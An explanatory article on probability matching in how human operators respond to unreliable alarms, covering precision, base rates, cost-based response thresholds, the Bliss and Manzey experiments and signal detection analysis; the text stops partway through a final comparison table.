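# Probability matching in operators' responses to unreliable alarms

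## What is probability matching, and what is the best policy for an unreliable alarm?

Probability matching is the habit of choosing an option about as often as that option turns out to be right. For example, a nurse who knows that one kind of monitor alarm is true one time in four might act on about one in four of those alarms. Psychologists described the habit in the 1950s in people guessing which of two lights would come on. Since the 1990s, alarm researchers have reported something similar in people responding to warnings that are often false.

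The habit looks like a mistake. If the nurse cannot tell the true alarms from the false ones, the best policy on average is to answer either all of them or none. Answering only some can at best tie with that policy, and only in one special case. Showing this takes school arithmetic and a few definitions, because alarm terms are easy to mix up.

### What an alarm gets right and wrong

A basic alarm either sounds or stays silent. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give smoke alarms, collision warnings in cars, intensive-care alarms and alerts in automated production as examples. The event an alarm is supposed to detect is either present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. When the event is present, an alarm that sounds is a hit and one that stays silent is a miss. When the event is absent, sounding is a false alarm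 and staying silent is a correct rejection.

The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real events for which the system raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it raises one. Precision, which the alarm literature calls positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of alarms that are true. Only precision measures how likely an alarm is to be true, which is what an operator wants to know when it goes off.

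Precision depends on the device, but also on the base rate: how often the event occurs among all the cases the system monitors. Bayes's theorem gives the formula:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction counts true alarms and the bottom counts all alarms.

An alarm's precision, the proportion of its alarms that are true, depends heavily on the base rate of faults. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, simulated a chemical plant whose alarm had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. At a base rate of 0.05, 50 of every 1,000 containers are faulty, and the alarm catches 40 of them. It also sounds for 380 of the 950 good containers, so only 40 of its 420 alarms are true, a precision of about 0.1. If the base rate rises to 0.8, the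 same alarm gives 640 true alarms and 80 false ones, and its precision is about 0.9. Manzey and colleagues produced conditions with precisions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 by changing only the base rate.

This system's hit rate is twice its false-alarm rate, so an alarm doubles any prior odds of a fault. Odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, which still makes a fault unlikely, and odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1.

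At the low base rate, this system gives false alarms for 40% of harmless containers (its false-alarm rate), and about 90% of its alarms are false. Using one phrase for both percentages causes a good deal of confusion.

A better detector helps, but less than one would think. Suppose a device catches 99% of real events and sounds for only 1% of harmless cases, and a real event happens once in 1,000 cases. In 100,000 cases, the device raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is 9%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the general point that even very sensitive detectors with very strict settings often have low precision, because dangerous conditions are usually rare.

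Designers can also reduce false alarms by making an alarm harder to set off, but the system then misses more real events. When a miss would be disastrous, more false alarms are preferable, so an alarm with low precision is not necessarily badly designed.

### Guessing which light will come on

The classic demonstration of matching is a simple game, described by Koehler and James (2014) in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*. On each trial either a green or a red light comes on, and the player earns a small sum for predicting which. Green has a 70% chance of coming on in every trial, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. In the first experiments of this type, by Grant, Hake and Hornseth in 1951 and Goodnow in 1955, people tended to predict green about 70% of the time and red about 30%.

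Matching costs them money. Someone who matches says green on 70% of trials and is right on 70% of those, which is 49% of all trials. They say red on the other 30% and are right on 30% of those, which adds 9%, for a total of 58%. Someone who says green every time is right 70% of the time.

The matcher does catch some reds, which may be part of the appeal. But in 100 trials, the 30 guesses of red win 9 trials that an all-green player would have lost and lose 21 that the all-green player would have won. Each guess of red gives the matcher a 30% chance of the prize instead of a 70% chance. Choosing the lower chance of the same prize violates stochastic dominance, one of the least controversial principles of rational choice.

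Accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of green guesses, from 30% for a player who never says green to 70% for one who always does, so saying green 70% of the time has no special advantage. A player who says green 85% of the time is right 64% of the time. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) call this over-matching, which means choosing the likelier option more often than matching predicts, but not always. They call always choosing it maximising.

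How firmly people hold to matching is less clear than textbooks suggest. Koehler and James report that people still match when they know the odds from the outset, so a failure to learn the odds cannot fully explain matching. But Saldana and colleagues gave adults 240 paid trials with two or three options, the best of which paid off 70% of the time, and found that people moved away from matching, at least in that setup. Participants chose the best option on about 70% of the first 60 trials, but significantly more often by the middle of the session.

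Responding to an alarm that nobody can check is much the same game. The operator bets that the alarm is true by acting, or that it is false by carrying on. For alarms, probability matching means that the response rate (the share of alarms on which a person acts) is about equal to the precision. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, reported that about 90% of their 138 students behaved this way. The alternative, which the alarm literature calls extreme responding, is to act on every alarm of a given kind or on none.

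The analogy fails in one important way. In the game, wrongly guessing green is as bad as wrongly guessing red, but responding to a false alarm might waste two minutes, while ignoring a real one might let the building burn down.

### The response threshold

Let p be the alarm's precision, C the loss from an unneeded response, and M the loss from a missed event, meaning the extra harm that follows because nobody acted.

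If the operator answers an alarm, the answer is unneeded with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost (the average over many such alarms) is (1 − p)C. If the operator ignores it, the event is real with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < pM

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + M), and therefore

p > C / (C + M)

The quantity on the right is the response threshold. Above it, answering every alarm has a higher expected value than ignoring every alarm. Below it, ignoring every alarm is better, and at the threshold the two policies have the same expected value.

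Botzer and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula, which they credit to Meyer (2004), with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. It is equivalent to the simpler version if M is the difference in value between a hit and a miss, and C is the difference between a correct rejection and a false alarm. The formula therefore still holds when responding to a true alarm has a drawback, which only makes M smaller.

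Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's version, which is to treat if the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with C gives the formula above. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the rule the same way and notes that it is a standard result in Bayesian decision theory.

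So far this compares answering everything with ignoring everything. What about answering some? Suppose the operator answers a share r of the alarms. The expected cost per alarm is

r(1 − p)C + (1 − r)pM

This is a straight line in r, and the lowest point of a sloping line is at one of its ends, so the best r is 0 or 1. If p is exactly at the threshold, the line is flat and every response rate does equally well. A mixture is therefore never better than both always responding and never responding.

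The proof is sound, but its assumptions often fail in real workplaces, especially the assumption that all the alarms look alike. If the operator can see a difference between them, there are two kinds of alarm with two precisions, and the rule applies to each kind separately. Suppose that 100 alarms with an overall precision of 0.25 consist of 40 with a precision of 0.55 and 60 with a precision of 0.05, and that both types of error are equally bad. The best policy is to answer all of the 40 and none of the 60, which produces 21 errors, compared with 25 for ignoring every alarm. An observer who could not see the difference would record a response rate of 40% and might conclude that the operator was irrational.

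The rule also assumes that the operator cannot cross-check, that is, use other data to find out whether an alarm is true before acting. Manzey and colleagues give remote smoke detectors and cockpit icing alerts as cases where no such data exist. Where such data do exist, cross-checking is a third option, and it may well be better than the other two.

Finally, the costs have to stay constant. The fiftieth unneeded response must cost as much as the first, which is doubtful if the same two people make all of them. The cost of a miss must also not change with the probability of the event. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how this condition can fail in medicine. When doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot that treatment was supposed to prevent, the standard formula includes the same harm twice, once in the probability and once in the cost.

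### One hundred alarms at a precision of 0.25

If 25 of 100 alarms that look alike are true, an operator who ignores them all misses 25 events, while one who answers them all makes 75 unneeded responses.

An operator who matches answers 25 alarms without knowing which alarms are true. On average, a quarter of the answered alarms are true, so 6.25 responses are useful and 18.75 are unneeded. The 75 ignored alarms contain the remaining 18.75 real events.

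| Policy | Unneeded responses | Missed events | Total cost if C = 1, M = 1 | Total cost if C = 1, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all | 0 | 25 | 25 | 500 |
| Match (answer 25%) | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 393.75 |
| Answer all | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

If a miss and an unneeded response are equally bad, the threshold for responding is 1/2. A precision of 0.25 is below that, so the best policy is to ignore every alarm, and matching gives an expected loss 1.5 times as large. If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unneeded response, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. The precision is now far above the threshold, so the best policy is to respond to every alarm, even though three quarters of the responses are unneeded. Matching then gives more than five times the expected loss of that policy.

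In both cases matching falls between the two extremes, so it has the small advantage of never doing as badly as full commitment to the wrong policy. But an operator who is unsure about the costs does better to make a best guess at their average values, compute the threshold, and then either always respond or never respond, depending on the threshold.

The example also shows that an alarm can deserve a response even if it is more likely false than true. One half is the right cut-off only when the two errors are equally bad. They were equally bad in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, who gave two points for each correct decision on an alarm and took away two for each wrong one, so a student who ignored alarms at a precision of 0.3 was maximising the payoff. Manzey and colleagues concede that misses in the field are often far more consequential than false alarms, so a plant operator who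 ignored alarms at the same precision could be making a terrible decision.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate the threshold probability of a wolf above which the villagers in Aesop's fable should respond. Six villagers each lose an hour by running up the hill, which costs $60 at $10 an hour. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep at $200 each, or $600. They pay the $60 whether or not there is a wolf, so responding to a real wolf saves them $540, and the threshold is 60 / (60 + 540), or 0.1. They should keep responding even if nine cries in ten are false. In the fable they gave up much sooner, so on these numbers they were at fault as well as the boy.

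Security teams that sort through alerts about possible network attacks are in a similar position. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assigns a loss of 10 to a missed attack and 1 to a false alarm. The threshold for investigating an alert is then a 1/11 (about 0.09) probability of a real attack, instead of the usual default of 0.5. An analyst who closes every alert that is probably false will therefore close many that should have been investigated.

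The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) includes a model for deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the allocation sequence or go outside it. The model treats wrongly moving a kidney out as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the kidney stays only if the estimated probability that it should stay is at least two-thirds. Similarly, if responding to a false alarm were twice as bad as ignoring a true one, the best policy would be to ignore an alarm even if it were true 60% of the time.

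The formula also works in reverse, which is useful when nobody has written down how bad each error is. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats whenever the risk of disease is 5% or more, and so behaves as if leaving the disease untreated were 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Similarly, an operator who ignores every alarm at a precision of 0.25 is behaving as if a miss were less than three times as bad as an unneeded response, and one who answers every alarm is behaving as if it were more than three times as bad. Either could be right. An operator who answers a quarter of the alarms is behaving as if a miss were less than three times as bad on most occasions and more than three times as bad on the rest, even though the harm from each error has not changed.

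## What did the first alarm experiments find?

The claim that people match their responses to an alarm's precision goes back to one experiment at the University of Central Florida. Bliss first reported it in a 1993 doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, and Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published it in *Ergonomics* in 1995 as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. Both reports describe 138 students, the same three levels of precision and the same main percentages, so they count as one piece of evidence for matching.

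The dissertation was about the cry-wolf effect, in which people answer alarms less often, or more slowly, after many false ones. In *Fellow Profile*, a later account of his career, Bliss describes the dissertation as one of the first attempts to show the effect in behaviour, following the lead of the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Probability matching is a much more specific claim, because it predicts how far responses fall as false alarms accumulate, not only that they fall.

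### The 138 students

The students did demanding work while the alarms went off. In the dissertation, they alternated between two tasks from the Automated Performance Test System, a computerised set of short tests, over three blocks of work. The 1995 paper covers two blocks of a single psychomotor task, which required both thought and hand control. This setup is closer to real alarm work than guessing lights, because answering an alarm takes attention away from something else.

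The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each had a low, medium or high level of urgency, signalled by a green, yellow or red light and a matching warning sound from civilian aircraft cockpits. The researchers analysed how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded. Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire, which Bliss used to check whether their backgrounds and opinions were related to how they handled the alarms.

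The researchers classed about 90% of the students as matchers and the other 10% or so as using an all-or-none policy. According to a 2014 summary of the study by Manzey and colleagues, this minority answered every alarm at a precision of 0.75 or none at 0.25. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task also had small but statistically significant effects on response rates.

These results come from the abstracts of the dissertation and the paper, except for the description of the minority. The abstracts do not include the mean response rate at each precision, how matchers were identified, what the students were told about reliability, or how their responses were scored. Manzey and colleagues later mention that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found a tendency to "over-respond", or answer more alarms than the precision would suggest. Manzey and colleagues do not give the size of this tendency.

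### How close is a match?

Over-responding complicates the main result. If students answered noticeably more than 25% of alarms at a precision of 0.25, they were not strictly matching, though their response rates may still have risen and fallen with precision. Manzey and colleagues cautiously write that most participants chose "a sort of" matching strategy.

The two percentages also add up, suspiciously, to the whole sample. There seem to be no students who answered, say, 60% of alarms at every precision, or 50% at the lowest precision and 90% at the highest. Perhaps no such students existed. Or perhaps the researchers counted everyone who was not all-or-none as a matcher, in which case the 90% figure shows only that most students answered some alarms and ignored others. That would still be interesting, but it would reveal little about what proportion of alarms they answered.

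A stricter rule would also be unreliable, because a person's response rate over a short run of alarms is a noisy measure of their habits. Suppose a student gets 20 alarms at a precision of 0.5 and answers each with a probability of 0.5. The student is matching perfectly, but has about a 96% chance of answering anywhere from 6 to 14 alarms, a response rate of 30% to 70%. A test wide enough to accept nearly all true matchers would also accept many people who were doing something else.

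It also matters whether each student was tested at all three precisions or only one. If a student answered about 25% of alarms when 25% were true, and did the same at 50% and 75%, that would be good evidence of matching, because all three rates are unlikely to agree by chance. A student who was tested only at 50%, and answered about half the alarms, might just have been undecided.

Students could also appear to be matching if they responded only to the most urgent alarms. If the three colours were equally common, a student who answered every red alarm and no green or yellow ones would have an overall response rate of 33%. At a precision of 0.25, that would look like matching with slight over-responding. The modest effect of urgency suggests that few students did this, since it would have produced a very large gap between the response rates for red and green alarms.

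### Was matching a mistake in this experiment?

Whether matching was a mistake depends on the scoring. If a missed event and an unneeded response counted equally as errors, an operator who matched scored lower than one who ignored every alarm when precision was 0.25, and lower by the same margin than one who answered every alarm when precision was 0.75. At a precision of 0.5, every response rate gives 50% correct, so matching did not lower anyone's score.

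Answering every alarm at a precision of 0.75 and none at 0.25 is the best combination only if a miss is between a third as bad and three times as bad as an unneeded response, although Manzey and colleagues call the all-or-none minority the more rational group. If a miss was more than three times as bad, answering every alarm was best at all three precisions, and the students who ignored every alarm at 0.25 were making a worse error than the matchers.

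Over-responding can also help or hurt. If a miss and an unneeded response are equally bad, ten extra responses per 100 alarms add five errors at a precision of 0.25, make no difference at 0.5 and remove five errors at 0.75. If misses are much worse than unneeded responses, the extra responses help at all three precisions.

The main task makes the losses from answering an alarm harder to estimate. An interruption probably does more harm during a difficult step than during a lull, so the threshold for responding may change from moment to moment. A student who answered alarms when the task was easy and ignored them when it was hard would have a good reason for a mixed response rate. Task difficulty did affect response rates, which fits this idea, but the effect was modest, so it probably explains only part of the mixing.

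It also matters whether the instructions gave the precision, because students who had to discover it would need to try out some alarms first. Those first alarms can mislead. At a precision of 0.25, about one student in nine would find that at least four of the first eight alarms were true. If students learned whether an alarm was true only by answering it, those who stopped answering would also stop learning about the alarms. Answering some alarms and ignoring others is therefore reasonable early in a session, and is puzzling only if it continues once students know the precision.

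The experiment is good evidence that most students mixed their responses, but weaker evidence that they mixed them at the matching rate. It does not settle whether mixing left them worse off.

### How quickly people respond

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, also studied low-precision warnings, but measured how long people took to respond to them. Participants worked on a tracking task in the background, and the researchers used bonuses and penalties to encourage both accurate tracking and rapid responses to warnings. Participants could not do perfectly at both, because responding at once took their attention off the tracking.

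Response times were short when precision was high and mostly long when it was low. Manzey and colleagues found that quick responses predominated at precisions of 0.39 and above, and that the clear shift to slow responses came at 0.25, the lowest level in the experiment.

In the middle-to-low range, the response times were bimodal, forming one fast cluster and one slow one. An average hides these clusters, since a mean of three seconds can come from half the responses taking one second and half taking five. The clusters can arise because each person hurries only some of the time, or because some people always hurry while others never do. Averages of how many alarms people answer are ambiguous in the same way.

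Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer. A simplified version of the choice shows how slowness could be optimal. Let T be the tracking score that a person loses by breaking off immediately instead of at a convenient moment, and let D be the penalty for a late response to a real danger. The person loses T whether or not the warning is true, but risks D only if it is true, which has probability p. Responding at once is therefore better when

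pD > T, or p > T / D

Someone who hurries at a precision of 0.39 but not at 0.25 is behaving as if T / D lies between those two values, so that a late response to a real danger is roughly 2.6 to 4 times as bad as the lost tracking. Those ratios are inferred from behaviour using this simple model and are not the payoffs that Getty and colleagues set. Nothing in the model makes 0.25 special. If a late response were ten times as bad as the lost tracking, hurrying would be worthwhile at any precision above 0.1.

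It also plausibly explains the two clusters. Close to the threshold, hurrying and waiting are almost equally good choices, so small differences between people, or between one moment and the next, could determine which one someone chooses.

### Slower is not the same as less often

Writers on alarms often cite the two 1995 papers together as evidence for the cry-wolf effect. Both show people reacting to low precision, but speed and response rate are different measures, and either can change without the other. At a precision of 0.25, a person might answer every alarm slowly, which is a cry-wolf effect without probability matching. Another person might match by answering only a quarter of the alarms, but answer those instantly.

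The slow person responds to every real event, but late, while the quick matcher responds to about a quarter of them on time and never responds to the rest. A late response may be no better than none when a car brakes just ahead. But if the danger develops slowly, as when a tank takes an hour to overflow, a 20-second delay is harmless, and the slow person does far better on the real events while making many more unneeded responses.

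A time limit can cause a slow response to be counted as no response. In the chemical-plant simulation by Manzey and colleagues, each container stayed at the control station for five seconds, so a student who needed six seconds to decide would have been recorded as ignoring the alarm. A slow response can also be a sign of care, if the person spends the time looking for other evidence that the alarm is true.

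For these reasons, the response times neither confirm nor contradict the matching result. The participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment may have handled the trade-off well because the payoffs were clear, choosing when to respond is easier than choosing whether to respond, or mixing fast and slow responses near a threshold barely reduces the payoff. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that measured both speed and response rate under the same payoffs.

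### Below one in four

Neither experiment tested alarms with a precision below 0.25. This is a serious gap because alarms for rare dangers often fall below that level. Bliss's later review of response strategies covered only precisions from 0.50 to 0.75, although Manzey and colleagues note that precisions under 0.50 are much more common in the field.

Results at precisions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are compatible with very different behaviour at lower precisions. People might keep matching, and answer 5% of alarms at a precision of 0.05. They might stop answering altogether below some precision. Or they might keep over-responding, and never answer fewer than, say, one alarm in five, however low the precision.

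Some of the literature on hospital alarms treats the matching result as a general rule. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, a study of a critical care unit at Kenyatta National Hospital, repeats the claim that people will answer about 90% of alarms if they perceive the system as 90% reliable, and about 10% if they perceive it as 10% reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested neither level. They also varied the actual share of true alarms, whereas the rule concerns perceived reliability, and an operator's perception may be very inaccurate.

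The 10% half of the rule would be hard to test with a short experiment. A person who answers each alarm with a probability of 0.1 has about a one in eight chance of answering none of the first 20, and would then be indistinguishable from someone who ignores every alarm. The two behaviors also have similar effects, since a person who matches misses nine real events in ten. If a miss is more than nine times as bad as an unneeded response, the best policy when 10% of alarms are real is to answer every alarm, and matching is nearly as far from that policy as ignoring them all.

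## Does an average that tracks precision mean that individuals match?

No, a group's average response rate can follow precision closely even when few or none of its members are matching. Manzey and colleagues found this in the first of their four experiments with a simulated chemical plant. They had expected most students to match at middling levels of precision. Up to a precision of 0.5, the averages seemed to support this expectation, but the individual records mostly did not.

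An operator who is good at telling true alarms from false ones will also answer about as many alarms as are true. Their overall response rate looks like probability matching, but they are picking out the true alarms, while a matcher answers the same share without telling them apart.

### Fifty-six students in a simulated plant

Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned each of 56 students to one of five levels of alarm precision (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). Each student had two jobs, mental arithmetic to work out how much of a chemical to order, and quality control. In the quality control job, about six containers a minute passed a control station, where a red light meant that the system had classified the contents as faulty and a green light meant that it had not. The student could send a container for rework or let it pass, but could not inspect it.

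The researchers took care that the students knew how good the alarm was. The students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. They then estimated how often the system was right and wrong, usually quite accurately, and the researchers showed them the true figures. Ignorance of the precision therefore cannot explain much of their later responses.

Participants then completed two blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer. A correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct chemical order earned 1.5. Points counted towards a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic €7. Because a correct decision gained as much as a wrong one lost, the response threshold was 0.5, or slightly higher since answering an alarm took a few clicks and left a little less time for the arithmetic.

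In the second block, students whose alarms had a precision of 0.1 answered about 16% of them on average, while those whose alarms had a precision of 0.7 or 0.9 answered nearly all of them. Manzey and colleagues then classified each student as all-or-none if the student answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and as mixed otherwise. Of the 56 students, 35 were all-or-none.

| Precision | Students | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all | Mean response rate of the mixed group |
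|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

(Manzey and colleagues give the totals in words. The split at the three lowest levels follows from the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests, which are one less than the number of people tested.)

By coincidence, the number of students who worked with alarms that had a precision of 0.5 or lower was also 35. Of these, 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 16 mixed their responses, and 3 answered nearly all alarms.

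The row for 0.3 shows that an average can mislead. If we count the five students who ignored nearly every alarm as answering 0%, and the one who answered nearly every alarm as answering 100%, then with the other five averaging 47%, the group mean is (5 × 0 + 5 × 0.47 + 1) / 11, or about 0.30. Matching predicts this mean, yet six of the 11 students responded the same way nearly every time, and the other five averaged well above 0.3.

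At every level, the mixed students answered more alarms than matching predicts, although the excess at 0.3 was not statistically significant. That exception is weak evidence for matching, because there were only five students and their rates varied a lot. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.77 for their mean rate, so it could have ruled out few alternatives to matching.

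Answering some alarms and ignoring others also lost students many points. At a precision of 0.3, each answered alarm lost 0.8 points on average and each ignored one gained 0.8. A student who answered 47% of about 47 alarms scored around 35 points less in a block than if they had ignored them all, as much as 23 correct chemical orders would earn.

At a precision of 0.5, students earned nothing on average from their alarm decisions, whatever they did. The four students who ignored nearly every alarm at this level showed what Manzey and colleagues call an extreme cry-wolf effect, but they may have found the best policy, because ignoring the alarms left more time for arithmetic.

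### What the 90% cut-off does

A cut-off below 100% makes sense because a student who meant to answer every alarm could easily miss a few while doing sums with five seconds per container. Under a 100% cut-off, one slip would have counted as mixed responding.

At a precision of 0.7, though, the cut-off matters a great deal. Most of the five students classed as mixed at that precision answered more than 80% of alarms, so a cut-off of 80% would have moved them into the all-or-none group. They may well have been trying to answer every alarm.

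At 0.1 the rule has a different flaw, because a perfect matcher answers 10% of alarms, which is exactly the cut-off. A student at this level saw about 42 alarms in a block. Someone who answered each with a probability of 0.1 would have a 59% chance of answering four or fewer, and would then count as ignoring nearly all of them. The remaining matchers would, by chance, have answered about 14% on average, so they would seem to be over-responding. The cut-off could therefore explain some of the gap between 0.1 and the observed 0.20, though probably not all of it.

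Manzey and colleagues knew that the two policies nearly coincide at precisions of 0.1 and 0.9. They predicted all-or-none responding at those levels because they expected people to match. The figure of 35 out of 56 somewhat overstates the evidence for the all-or-none policy, since 18 of the 35 came from the two levels where the policies are hard to tell apart. At 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 together, 17 students responded all-or-none and 17 gave mixed responses.

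An even split is far from the result of the 1995 experiment, in which Bliss, Gilson and Deaton classed about 90% of students as matchers, but it is close to what Bliss reported later. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss's 2003 review of his own experiments found all-or-none rates of up to 52% when people could not check the alarms.

The buzzer in training, the disclosed figures and the plain payoffs might have pushed students in the 2014 experiment towards all-or-none policies, and analysing only the second block might have made those policies more common in the results. The five groups' average response rates differed more in the second block than in the first, which suggests that practice mattered. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature mattered most.

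### How people who never match can produce a matching average

Suppose 20 people work with an alarm that has a precision of 0.25. If 15 of them ignore every alarm and 5 answer every one, the mean response rate is 25% even though nobody is matching.

Such a coincidence can happen at every level of precision if people have different response thresholds. Suppose each person answers every alarm when the precision is above their own threshold and none when it is below. The mean response rate is then the share of people whose thresholds are lower than the precision. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of people have one below 0.25, half have one below 0.5, and so on. The mean response rate therefore equals the precision at every level, even though each person answers either all the alarms or none.

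Thresholds may well vary when nobody has stated the costs, because people can reasonably disagree about how bad a miss is.

The students in the simulated plant did not have evenly spread thresholds. If they had, about 70% of the group at a precision of 0.7 would have answered every alarm and the rest none, but nobody in that group ignored nearly all the alarms. Fixed, equal payoffs probably kept most thresholds near the middle, which would also explain why the average jumped between 0.5 and 0.7 instead of rising steadily.

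Anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know which pattern produced the average. If a quarter of the nurses on a ward answer every alarm and the rest answer none, a manager needs to find out why they disagree about how serious a missed event is compared with a needless response. If every nurse answers a quarter of the alarms, they may agree about that and be misusing the probability that an alarm is real. Both wards miss the same number of events on average, but in the first ward all the misses affect patients of the nurses who never respond.

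Psychologists have known since at least 1956, when William Estes wrote about inferring individual behaviour from group curves, that an average can misrepresent the individuals in it. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019), participants repeatedly saw the results of a safe option and a gamble with a 15% chance of a bad outcome, and estimated the chance that the bad outcome would come next. On average, the estimates were low just after a bad outcome and then climbed, as if everyone thought another was becoming due. But when the researchers fitted each person's estimates separately, the estimates rose and then fell for 51% of participants, rose steadily for 26%, and showed no trend for 23%.

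The best way to find out whether individuals match is to test each person at several levels of precision. Manzey and colleagues tested each student at only one, so it is unknown whether a student who answered 47% of alarms at a precision of 0.3 would have answered more at 0.5.

Response rates in their mixed groups rise steadily from 0.20 to 0.84, and are 0.10 to 0.17 above the precision at each step. This is decent evidence that roughly half of people respond in some graded way. But each rate is an average of a few people, so it could also hide differences between them, though to a lesser extent.

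### People who can partly tell which alarms are true

Even when people are tested one at a time, a response rate that equals the alarms' precision does not prove probability matching, because the person may be able to tell true alarms from false ones. A nurse who always knows whether an alarm is true would answer every true alarm and no false ones. That nurse would answer 25% of alarms when the precision is 0.25 and 75% when it is 0.75.

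Most people with some evidence of their own fall between this nurse and one who knows nothing. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, gives their best response rate.

Suppose that the nurse's evidence is the length of the alarm. False alarms last 8 seconds on average and true ones 12 seconds, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d prime"), and it measures how well the evidence separates true alarms from false ones. Here d' is 1. The nurse's best policy is to choose a cut-off and answer only the alarms that last longer.

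Let x be the length of an alarm, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint of 10 seconds. True alarms are centred on d'/2 and false ones on −d'/2. Dividing the height of one bell curve by the height of the other shows that a length of x is e^(d'x) times as common among true alarms as among false ones. By Bayes's theorem, if the precision is p, the odds that this particular alarm is true are

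p / (1 − p) × e^(d'x)

When a miss and an unneeded response are equally bad, the nurse should answer if these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the best cut-off:

c* = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formula in this form, with the probability of a real event in place of p. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain the substitution by saying that the right probability is the base rate before an alarm and the alarm's precision after it sounds. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, include unequal costs, which in the notation used here means multiplying (1 − p) / p by C/M before taking the logarithm.

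With a precision of 0.25 and a d' of 1, the cut-off is 14.4 seconds, which is ln 3, or 1.10, standard deviations above the midpoint. The nurse will answer Φ(d'/2 − c*) of the true alarms, or 27%, and Φ(−d'/2 − c*) of the false ones, or 5%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Since a quarter of the alarms are true, the overall response rate is 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.11.

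If the lengths had a standard deviation of only 2 seconds, d' would be 2 and the best cut-off would fall to 11.1 seconds. The nurse would then answer 67% of true alarms and 6% of false ones, or about 21% of all alarms. The same steps give the other ideal rates.

| Precision | No evidence | Weak evidence (d' = 1) | Stronger evidence (d' = 2) | Perfect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
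| 0.50 | any rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

As the evidence improves, the best policy changes from answering all or none of the alarms to answering a share that looks like matching. A researcher who saw response rates of 21%, 50% and 79% would very probably report matching, and over a short run of alarms no test could distinguish those rates from the 25%, 50% and 75% that exact matching would produce. At a precision of 0.5, the overall response rate can't distinguish matching from good use of the evidence, because everyone who uses the evidence well answers half the alarms, however good the evidence is.

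People can also appear to over-respond when a miss is worse than an unneeded response. If it is three times as bad and d' is 2, the ideal response rates rise to about 33%, 63% and 87%. Overall, this would look like matching by people who respond slightly too often, which is roughly how Manzey and colleagues describe the students of 1995. Nothing suggests that those students could tell true alarms from false ones with a d' of 2, but their overall response rates could not show that they were guessing.

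### Imperfect use of good evidence

Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments, from laboratory detection tasks to factory inspection, in which people moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough when the odds or payoffs changed. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the likelihood ratio at the cut-off.

An operator who adjusts too little to precision can closely resemble one who is matching. Suppose the nurse with weak evidence moves the cut-off only half as far from the midpoint as the formula requires, to 12.2 seconds instead of 14.4 at a precision of 0.25. The nurse then answers 23% of alarms at that precision, 50% at 0.5 and 77% at 0.75. These rates are closer to matching than those of the nurse who uses stronger evidence perfectly, even though the nurse with weak evidence is not trying to match.

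The following table compares these ways of responding to 100 alarms at a precision of 0.25.

| Way of responding | True alarms answered | False alarms answered | All alarms answered | Errors per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25 |
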